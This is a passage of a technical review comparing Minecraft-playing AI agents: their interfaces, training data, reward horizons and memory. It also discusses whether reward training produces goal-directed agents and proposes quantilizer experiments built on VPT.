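| Lumine | About 1,950 hours, one game | Completed story missions in two games | Up to five hours |

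Training on more games and more data did not produce agents that could complete longer tasks. NitroGen trained on about 20 times as much play as Lumine, but it chooses its actions from a single image and can't plan far ahead. Lumine keeps only its 20 most recent steps in full, but it also keeps the reasoning it has written, so a plan can remain available long after the images that prompted it have been dropped. Memory and reasoning therefore seem more important for long tasks than experience of many games, but the agents were tested too differently to establish this.

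Game-TARS did best in Minecraft when it reasoned only at important moments. It succeeded in 63% of tasks that way, compared with 55% without written reasoning and 45% when it reasoned at every step. Written reasoning can help an agent remember its goal, but *Game-TARS* attributes part of the harm from constant reasoning to cases where the model wrongly decided that it had reached its goal and stopped.

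SIMA 2 has a short memory, and its developers list very long tasks as a weakness. They partly addressed this by adding Gemini Pro as a planner. It watches the recent video, sends SIMA 2 instructions, and writes a summary to read the next time it runs. Together, the two models followed a diagram to gather materials and build a campfire. Planners had already helped Minecraft agents in much the same way, but the campfire build was a demonstration, with no success rate to compare with the Minecraft results.

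Lumine's long missions are also less like the diamond task than their length suggests. Story missions in these games usually come with text that explains what to do next and markers that show where to go, while a Minecraft player has to work out that iron comes before diamonds. The three games also share many menus and symbols. Lumine followed objectives for hours in games it had never played, which is more than any other agent in the table did, but the games supplied most of those objectives. It might do much worse if the mission text and markers were hidden.

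## How far the results can be compared

The main Minecraft agents played under such different rules that ranking them by success rate would mean little. Better evidence comes from comparisons within one project, where a team changed part of its method and kept most of the rest the same.

### The systems side by side

| | VPT after reinforcement learning | DreamerV3 | Dreamer 4 | Voyager | Gemini 4 team |
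|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controls | Mouse and keyboard | 25 ready-made actions | Mouse and keyboard | Programs | Programs |
| Observations | 128 × 128 image | 64 × 64 image, inventory, health | 640 × 360 image | Text | Text |
| Breaking blocks | Normal speed | A few steps per block | Normal speed | Library handles it | Library handles it |
| Crafting | Drag items in a menu | One action | Drag items in a menu | Function call | Function call |
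| Reward in Minecraft | Milestones, some counted several times | First of each of 12 items | Predicted by a model, for 20 tasks | None | None |
| Human data | 70,000 hours of web video, 1,962 hours of recorded play | None | 2,541 hours of recorded play | Text, Minecraft share unknown | Text, Minecraft share unknown |
| Practice in the game | 194,000 hours | 1,400 hours | None | None before the test | None before the test |
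| Computing | Pretraining, then 80 GPUs for 6 days | 1 GPU for 9 days | 256 to 1,024 TPUs | GPT-4's training, amount unknown | Gemini's training, amount unknown |
| Length of test | 10 minutes | 30 minutes or until death | 60 minutes | Up to 160 rounds of prompting | 27 hours, until the win |
| Result | Diamond in almost 20% of games | Diamond in 0.4% of games | Diamond in 0.7% of games | Diamond tool in one run of three | Ender Dragon killed in the only run |

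The table omits some small but important differences. DreamerV3 also observes the largest number of each item it has held at once since the game began. Hafner and colleagues included this input to indicate which milestones the agent had reached. VPT had to infer them from the screen and about six seconds of memory.

The DreamerV3 paper also changed when a game ends. The original competition software stopped the game as soon as the agent broke diamond ore, often before it had picked up the diamond and earned the reward. The paper's version lets the game continue, so the same agent could have a higher diamond rate in that version than in the original.

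### Converting frames to hours

At 20 steps a second, an hour of play is 72,000 steps, so

VPT: 1.4 × 10¹⁰ / 72,000 ≈ 194,000 hours
DreamerV3: 10⁸ / 72,000 ≈ 1,400 hours.

VPT had about 140 times as much practice as DreamerV3, though the practice figures for both are approximate. In an appendix, Baker and colleagues give VPT's total as 16.8 billion frames, which would be 233,000 hours. The DreamerV3 paper describes 100 million steps as about 100 days, but at 20 steps a second they come to 58 days.

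DreamerV3 could also fit more attempts at mining and crafting into each hour of practice. Collecting eight logs takes 480 steps of hitting trees at normal speed, but only 24 if each log takes three steps. The ratio of 140 therefore overstates VPT's advantage in useful practice.

DreamerV3 also trained on each stored step about 32 times, for a total of 44,000 hours of material, while VPT used each frame at most once to improve its policy. Counting these repeats, VPT used about four times as much material as DreamerV3 during reinforcement learning, rather than 140 times as much.

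VPT's 70,000 hours of video and 194,000 hours of practice shouldn't be added together, because they provide different kinds of information. The video contained no rewards, but it showed people using furnaces, which an untrained agent might not do in thousands of hours of practice. Text is even harder to convert into hours of practice, because nobody outside the developers knows how much of a language model's training text is about Minecraft, and reading once that an iron pickaxe takes three ingots could replace many games of trial and error.

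Comparisons of computing power have similar problems. The DreamerV3 paper compares its nine days on one GPU with VPT's nine days on 720 GPUs. But those 720 GPUs trained the largest VPT model, which had 0.5 billion parameters. The agent that found diamonds had 248 million parameters and was trained with half as many passes through the video. If computation is proportional to parameters times data, pretraining the smaller model took about a quarter as much, or 1,600 GPU-days. Reinforcement learning took another 480 GPU-days and also used 56,719 CPUs. The GPU total is still more than 200 times DreamerV3's nine GPU-days, though DreamerV3 used a newer GPU.

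The Gemini team's $520 cost, given in the headline of Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind says four AI agents beat Minecraft in 27 hours*, covers only the tokens the agents used. It excludes the cost of training the model, and the agents got their knowledge of the game from that training.

### What the success rates measure

"Every agent found a diamond at some point in training" describes a whole training run. It means that the algorithm reliably discovers diamonds, but a trained agent may still rarely get one in a single game, as with DreamerV3, whose rate was 0.4% per game.

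VPT's rate of almost 20% is a trained agent's chance of success in one ten-minute game, and extrapolating from it to longer games would be risky. In the comparison with JARVIS-1, VPT's success rate for the diamond pickaxe rose from 2.5% in 20 minutes to 3% in an hour. If its chance of success had been the same in every 20 minutes, the rate for an hour would have been 1 − 0.975³ ≈ 7.3%, so some games evidently go wrong in ways that extra time doesn't fix.

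The Gemini team's win shows that the task is possible for such a team, but it is little evidence of the team's reliability. A team with only a 5% chance of winning could also win on its first attempt. The Gemini team also had no short time limit and took 27 hours. If DreamerV3 played 30-minute games for that long, it would have about a 20% chance of finding at least one diamond, and VPT would almost certainly find one playing ten-minute games.

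Average times can mislead as well. Hafner and colleagues report that Dreamer 4 took an average of 20.7 minutes to find a diamond, about the same as an experienced player, but this average covers only the seven of 1,000 games in which it found one. Its average of 13.3 minutes for an iron pickaxe likewise covers only the 29% of games in which it succeeded. Faldor and colleagues report a similar time, 14 minutes, for the Gemini team's first iron tools, but that is the time of the fastest of four players in one game.

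Total reward is even harder to interpret across papers, because it depends on how many points each item earns. Tang and colleagues report 11.7 for GPT-4o with a learned controller. On the competition's scale, where a diamond alone earns 1,024 points, this would mean getting little further than a crafting table, which brings the total to 11. If each of the 12 items earned one point, it would mean finding a diamond in most games, but the same table gives JARVIS-1 a score of 12.3, which is above that scale's maximum of 12. The table's scores can be used to compare the agents in it, but not to estimate how often any of them found a diamond.

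### Comparisons in which little else changes

VPT's two pretrained starting points, the general imitator and the early-game imitator, make a good comparison because they had the same interface, rewards, time limit and KL penalty. The early-game imitator was trained further on a subset of the web video both had already seen, which changed its likely behaviour without adding new footage. Only the early-game imitator went on to make iron tools and find diamonds. This is evidence that an agent's initial tendencies affect what it can later learn from reward, but the size of the effect is uncertain because each was run only once.

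The comparison with VPT's random network is slightly less controlled. A random network has no useful behaviour for a KL penalty to preserve, so Baker and colleagues gave it an entropy bonus instead. The difference in results is so large that this change probably doesn't matter. The experiment shows that human video made reinforcement learning work with these rewards on the native interface, but not that human video would be necessary with easier controls.

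The offline agents in Dreamer 4 can be compared to study imitation, because all but VPT learned from the same recordings and played on the same interface. The task input and the pretrained features each helped. Comparing Dreamer 4 before and after imagination training also isolates the effect of reinforcement learning unusually well. This training froze the large network and updated only the small ones that choose actions and estimate future reward, so the agent improved by making better use of features it already had.

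The experiments with planners and controllers show that knowing what to do and being able to do it are partly separate. DEPS did far better with an ideal controller, which is strong evidence that weak control limited its performance. Tang and colleagues gave the planner, the controller and the combination the same observations and actions, and they base their main claim on those results. They sensibly treat Voyager and JARVIS-1 as context, because those systems used their own code and prompts, so their results aren't directly comparable.

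Tang and colleagues also tested whether the controller benefits from a world model. A controller without one scored 9.7, compared with 11.0 for the Dreamer-style controller and 11.2 for one with a transformer world model. This is a much better test of world models than comparing DreamerV3 with VPT, but the advantage is small. GPT-4o with a controller scored from 9.6 to 11.7 across the team's Minecraft experiments, so an advantage of 1.3 to 1.5 points could partly be noise.

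### Conclusions that don't follow

The results don't show that world models beat pretraining. DreamerV3 used no human data and much less computing than VPT, but VPT found diamonds about 50 times as often, with harder controls. One could use the same two papers to argue for either method. On a logarithmic scale, the difference in success is

ln(20% / 0.4%) ≈ 3.9 = prior + interface + reward + practice + other differences,

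where each term is the effect of that difference between the projects. There is one equation and at least five unknowns, so the prior could have almost any effect. Dreamer 4 also makes the question itself less clear, because its world model is a form of pretraining on human play.

VPT, whose agent practised in the real game, found diamonds far more often than Dreamer 4, whose agent practised in a world model. But the two projects also differed in their rewards and in how much video they used, so the results don't show that practice in the real game works better.

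The Gemini team never had to aim a mouse or hold down a key, so its result doesn't show that language models are better than reinforcement learning at controlling a player, even though killing the dragon is a much harder goal than getting a diamond. The DreamerV3 paper makes a similar point about Voyager, which obtained items about as advanced as DreamerV3's but relied on a library built specifically for the game.

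### The missing experiment

A better experiment would use one interface, one reward and one time limit, and cross each kind of prior with reinforcement learning on and off. It could compare five starting points:

1. A random network.
2. A random network that clones 100 hours of recorded play.
3. A network that first clones a large amount of human play, then the same 100 hours.
4. A network that first learns to predict video of that play, then clones the 100 hours.
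5. A network pretrained on text and images that then clones the 100 hours.

The shared 100 hours would teach the last four networks the controls. Without that training, a language model could not connect what it had learned about iron pickaxes to the actions that make one, and its failure would be little evidence about the value of text. All the networks should be similar in size. Each would have to work out the order of the steps without a list of prompts like Dreamer 4's, which would give every agent information that the fifth might have learned from text.

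On the native interface, the random network would probably score close to zero with or without reinforcement learning, so DreamerV3's simplified actions would be a better choice for the main experiment, with the most informative conditions repeated on the native interface. Simplified actions would also take much less compute. Five reinforcement learning runs from each starting point would take about 220 GPU-days if each run used as much compute as DreamerV3's, compared with 12,000 if each used as much as VPT's.

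The main measure should be how often the trained agent makes an iron pickaxe, because diamonds are too rare. The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the 5% significance level. Meeting it would take about 4,700 test games per agent to distinguish a diamond rate of 0.5% from one of 1%. Dreamer 4's iron pickaxe rate was 17% before imagination training and 29% after, and detecting that difference would take only about 190 games per agent. Training runs would still need to be repeated, because even thousands of games with one trained agent can't show how much the result depends on luck during training.

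Among recent work, Dreamer 4's offline test comes close to this design. It gives the following rates for iron pickaxes:

| Starting network | Imitation only | Imitation, then reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.6% | Not reported |
| Gemma 3 | 11.2% | Not reported |
| World model | 16.9% | 29.0% |

Hafner and colleagues could in principle fill the two gaps by letting the other two agents practise inside their existing world model. Reinforcement learning roughly doubled the odds of getting an iron pickaxe for the agent that started from the world model. If it did the same for the others, the success rate would rise to about 20% for the Gemma agent and 1.2% for the agent that started from a random network. A much larger rise for the Gemma agent would suggest that pretraining on text and images had given it useful knowledge that imitation alone didn't bring out.

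## What keeps each agent on course

Getting a diamond takes much longer than the trained policies can remember or their rewards encourage them to look ahead. The agents stay on course largely because something outside the policy, such as the items they carry or a list of prompts, records their progress. It is harder to say whether training also gave them goals of their own. The three main accounts of how it might have done so predict almost the same behaviour in ordinary play.

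### How far ahead reward reaches

A reward n steps away counts for γⁿ of its value, where γ is the discount factor. The weights on all future steps add up to 1/(1 − γ), which Hafner and colleagues call the discount horizon. For DreamerV3, γ is 0.997, so the horizon is 1/0.003 ≈ 333 steps, or 17 seconds of play. Rewards beyond the horizon still count, but their weight shrinks quickly, from 37% at 333 steps to 5% at 1,000. For a diamond 24,000 steps away, the weight is

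0.997^24,000 = e^(24,000 × ln 0.997) ≈ e^(−72.1) ≈ 5 × 10⁻³².

VPT uses a discount factor of 0.999, which gives a horizon of 1,000 steps, or 50 seconds. Dreamer 4 uses the same discount factor. The distances in the table are rough figures for human players.

| Reward | Steps away | Weight at 0.997 | Weight at 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crafting table, from the start | 970 | 5% | 38% |
| Stone tools, from the start | 2,790 | 0.02% | 6% |
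| Diamond, from the iron pickaxe | 10,000 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 0.005% |
| Diamond, from the start | 24,000 | 5 × 10⁻³² | 4 × 10⁻¹¹ |

The diamond's reward therefore can't be guiding DreamerV3 at the start of a game, because ordinary errors in the critic would be far larger than the reward's discounted value. Even the 0.01-point penalty for losing a heart outweighs a diamond that is more than about 1,530 steps (77 seconds) away.

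Milestone rewards divide the route to the diamond into stretches short enough for the next reward to guide the agent. A human player needs about 420 actions to get from a crafting table to a wooden pickaxe, and a reward that far away is discounted to 28% of its value. DreamerV3 needs fewer actions because blocks break faster in its version of the game. There is no milestone between the iron pickaxe and the diamond, so a distant diamond gives the agent almost no incentive to keep searching.

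These figures cover only what training encourages. A policy could still acquire a longer-range aim as a by-product of learning something else, but the diamond's reward would do very little to strengthen it.

VPT's direct memory covers 128 frames, or 6.4 seconds, and its reward horizon is about eight times as long. Training can therefore reinforce an action for a result that comes after the action has left this memory. Some information may last longer, because the network can use stored results from earlier frames, which themselves drew on frames before them. With four attention layers, information could in principle reach back about 512 frames, or 26 seconds, which is 4% of a ten-minute game. Baker and colleagues also kept the memory intact when the agent died, so that it could react to its death.

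### What carries progress from one stretch to the next

DreamerV3 has the most explicit record of its progress, in two lists that give its current and highest count of each item. The second list matters because the agent earns a point for each milestone only once. After it turns all its logs into planks, its current log count is zero, so without the second list it might lack the information to predict whether another log would earn a point.

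With this information, a policy could get a diamond by following about a dozen local rules. If it has a wooden pickaxe but no cobblestone, it mines stone. If it has three ingots, two sticks and a crafting table nearby, it makes an iron pickaxe. Only the last rule would need to mention diamonds. DreamerV3 also keeps a running summary of the game, which could in principle keep information from the beginning, but training adjusts the summary over sequences of only 64 steps (3.2 seconds).

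VPT has to read its progress from the screen. The bar at the bottom shows some of its items, and the world preserves much of its earlier work, such as the tunnels it dug and the crafting tables it placed. An agent that faces stone with a pickaxe in its hand can keep mining without remembering why it went underground. This record is fragile, because death empties the inventory and a distant crafting table doesn't help an agent that has forgotten where the table is.

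Dreamer 4 relies on its list of prompts to put the steps in order. Hafner and colleagues leave long-term memory and the automatic discovery of subgoals to future work.

The prompt "mine diamond" also stays in place throughout the final search, but the policy may not have learned what to do for most of it. It learned from sequences of at most 256 frames in which players completed a task. If each one included the moment of success, the diamond examples covered only the last 13 seconds before a player mined a diamond. Those seconds would show how to approach and break the ore, but very little of the search.

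Language-model agents keep their goal in text, which discounting doesn't affect, so the words "defeat the Ender Dragon" are as clear in hour 26 as at the start.

| Agent | Reward horizon in Minecraft | Memory | What carries progress | Where the final goal appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 17 seconds | Running summary | Current and highest item counts | Last of 12 training rewards |
| VPT after reinforcement learning | 50 seconds | 6.4 seconds directly | Items on screen, changes to the world | Last of the training rewards |
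| Dreamer 4 | 17 seconds | 9.6 seconds | List of prompts, items on screen | Last prompt |
| DEPS | None for the planner | Text | Current plan, reports on the inventory | Planner's prompt |
| Gemini 4 team | None | Text and shared notes | Notes, chat, items, changes to the world | Each agent's instructions |

The Gemini team's goal was the easiest to inspect and change. VPT may not have a goal, but if it does, replacing it would take further training.

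### Imitators as predictors

According to the predictor account, which comes from discussions of language models, an imitator has no goals but can produce the behaviour of someone who has them. For example, a network that predicts players' actions will act like a builder when the recent frames show building, and like a miner when they show mining.

The main argument for this view is based on how imitators are trained. VPT's behavioural cloning trained the policy on recordings, without having it play, so its own choices never affected what it saw next or how well it scored. It therefore had no opportunity to learn to prefer one outcome to another. Reinforcement learning scores an action by what follows, so on this account reward is what turns a predictor into an optimiser.

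In a preliminary experiment, Baker and colleagues added captions of what players were saying in the videos, such as that they were going to chop trees, to the policy's input, and found that the captions could weakly steer it. If the same network can take on different aims when its input changes, the aim seems to come at least partly from the input.

### Reward as a source of habits

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) doubts that reward usually produces an agent that optimises for reward. When a reward arrives, the training algorithm strengthens whatever led to it. Suppose someone rewards a robot for putting rubbish in a bin. The robot was probably responding to the rubbish and not thinking about reward, so training strengthens a routine such as grabbing any rubbish in view, rather than a thought about reward.

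Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably chooses getting the reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting the reward. He argues that selecting the agents that earn the most reward doesn't favour reward optimisers in particular, because training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent earns reward only by reaching the goal, and the goal is the only red object, training also selects for reaching red objects. In Minecraft, a reward for obtaining cobblestone would select equally for an agent that pursues reward, one that pursues cobblestone, and one that digs whenever it holds a wooden pickaxe.

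In a later note, Turner limits the argument to methods that adjust a policy directly from reward without learning a model of the environment, such as PPO and REINFORCE. VPT's algorithm is a variant of PPO, so the argument covers it. DreamerV3 learns a model, but it trains its actor with REINFORCE on generated sequences. The finished actor doesn't look ahead, so the argument seems to fit it reasonably well too.

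Language models are a harder case, and Turner had not analysed reinforcement learning that starts from one. Their pretraining text discusses reward, so they may already have thoughts about reward that reinforcement learning can strengthen. A Minecraft policy trained only on images and actions has no obvious source of such thoughts.

### Goals inherited from people

A reply in *when is reward ever the optimization target*, an online discussion of Turner's essay, gives the training data a larger role. It argues that a network trained only to predict can become goal-directed by imitating the goal-directed agents who produced the data. This requires rich data, a large enough network and enough computing power. A network that lacks any of these will learn only surface patterns.

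In both the inherited-goal account and the predictor account, prediction can produce goal-directed behaviour, but the accounts differ over what the network contains. If the best way to predict someone who plans is to plan, a network that imitates well may contain a planning mechanism that also works for its own actions.

The same reply in *when is reward ever the optimization target* also challenges the habit account. In its example, an agent chooses between two levers, and only the left one gives a reward. A simple network with no memory learns to pull the left lever and keeps pulling it after the levers are swapped. A network that remembers its past rewards, and has trained through many swaps, changes levers after about five failures, even though its weights stay fixed.

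Bayes' rule shows why waiting for several failures can be sensible. Suppose the good lever pays 80% of the time, the bad one pays 20%, and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a swap has just happened. Each failure multiplies the odds of a swap by 0.8/0.2 = 4, so after five failures the odds are

(1/999) × 4⁵ ≈ 1.02,

or slightly better than even. A method that does no planning of its own has trained a network to track where the reward is.

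The main Minecraft policies had little chance to learn to adapt when the reward changes. VPT receives no signal of the reward it has earned. DreamerV3 receives a list of its highest item counts, which is almost a record of its rewards, but the same 12 items earned rewards throughout training, so training gave it no practice in responding to a change. If researchers stopped rewarding logs and started rewarding dirt, a frozen DreamerV3 policy would probably keep collecting logs. Its world model would still be useful, because the researchers could replace the reward predictor and retrain the actor on generated sequences without further play.

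### How the accounts fare on the evidence

DreamerV3 shows that an agent can follow a long chain of steps without learning its goals by imitation, although people wrote its list of milestones. It also separates predicting outcomes from pursuing goals more clearly than the other agents do, since its world model and actor are separate networks.

Dreamer 4's results before imagination training fit the predictor account better than the inherited-goal account. Some of the recorded players were trying to get diamonds, but without prompts the clone almost never got as far as an iron pickaxe. It may have learned many aims without a way to stick to one. Yue and colleagues' policies learned the route to a set of buttons in Quake better than the reason for taking it, which also suggests that imitation passes on actions more easily than purposes.

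For VPT after reinforcement learning, much of the evidence is ambiguous. The reward covers eight logs, although five are enough to craft everything on the list, and Baker and colleagues report that the agent rarely collects the extra three. This might look like evidence against a reward optimiser, since the logs are worth 3/8 of a point. But collecting them takes at least 180 steps, which delays every later reward and reduces its value by

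1 − 0.999^180 ≈ 16%.

If the rest of the game is worth more than about two discounted points, skipping the logs is better. An agent with a habit of collecting a few logs and moving on would also skip them, so this behaviour doesn't show whether the agent is weighing rewards or following a habit. The example of the villager under the leaves doesn't settle this either.

Other work from 2025 and 2026 suggests that "habit" covers a wide range of behaviour. GROW's policy persisted at tasks it had not practised, and the Sokoban agents seemed to represent their future moves, though their training method had no built-in planning. But the small Craftax agent seemed to have only reflexes. Training on reward can apparently produce either kind of behaviour, depending on the task and the network.

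Another participant in *when is reward ever the optimization target* distinguishes agents that act from habit, agents that choose actions by predicting their outcomes, and agents that choose a future state and then plan how to reach it. The finished VPT and DreamerV3 policies seem closest to the first description. The Gemini team fits the third, since it decided to obtain twelve Eyes of Ender and then worked out how. Its success doesn't show which account is right, because its model had learned from both human text and reward.

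Two changes to the start of a game could distinguish between the accounts better than ordinary play does. Researchers could fill the memory of VPT's imitation-only version with frames of someone building a house. They could also give the reward-trained version three diamonds, so it needs only a crafting table and two sticks to make the diamond pickaxe.

| Test | Predictor account | Habit account | Inherited-goal account |
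|---|---|---|---|
| Either version in an ordinary new world | Usual sequence of items | Usual sequence of items | Usual sequence of items |
| Imitator with a builder's memory | Continues building | No clear prediction, since there was no reward | Returns to its own aim |
| Reward-trained agent with three diamonds | Makes the diamond pickaxe, then collects other rewarded items | Probably works through the usual items | Makes the diamond pickaxe and has less reason to continue |

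The diamond test would need many games and a comparison with human players, since the unfamiliar start could also explain a failure to use the diamonds.

### VPT as the basis for a quantilizer

An imitator without goals of its own could also be useful for research on safer agents. One suggestion is to use VPT for experiments on quantilizers, which pick at random from the better actions a human might take instead of searching for the single best one. A quantilizer is meant to do better than a typical person without resorting to extreme strategies that people would almost never try.

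The imitator chooses action a with probability p(a). A quantilizer ranks the possible actions by how useful they seem, keeps the top-ranked actions that make up a fraction q of the imitator's probability, and samples from them. It chooses each action it keeps with probability p(a)/q, so if the imitator does something harmful with probability x, the quantilizer does it with probability at most x/q.

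A quantilizer needs an imitator that already succeeds reasonably often. Dreamer 4's clone made an iron pickaxe in 16.9% of games. If a quantilizer could choose among whole games and kept the best 16.9%, it would make an iron pickaxe every time. An accident that happened in 1% of the clone's games would happen in at most 0.01/0.169 ≈ 6% of the quantilizer's. The early-game version of VPT made no iron pickaxes in 1,000 games, so q, the fraction of games kept, would probably have to be below 0.001. The limit on a 1% accident would then be above 100%, so it would give no protection.

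How often the quantilizer chooses also matters. If it kept the better half of the actions at every step, a harmful sequence could become up to twice as likely with each step, and up to 1,024 times as likely as under the imitator after ten steps, or half a second. Choosing among longer stretches of play would avoid most of this problem. For example, researchers could save the game, let the imitator make n attempts from that point, and keep the best one. Any given attempt would then be at most n times as likely as under the imitator. This method also favours lucky attempts, so a fairer test would use a world model to compare plans before the agent acts.

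The KL penalty in VPT's reinforcement learning doesn't provide the same protection, because it puts no fixed limit on how much more likely a rare action can become. A quantilizer would incur an infinite penalty by this measure, because it completely rules out some of the imitator's actions. Dreamer 4's penalty measures KL in the opposite direction, which puts a quantilizer at a distance of exactly ln(1/q) from the imitator, or about 1.8 for q = 0.169. But a limit on this average distance still allows some rare actions to become much more common.

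Minecraft would make it easy to measure both the benefits and the harm. Researchers could score each attempt by how much wood the agent collects and separately count the village houses it damages. They could then lower q, check whether the wood increases faster than the damage, and compare the result with an agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning to collect wood.
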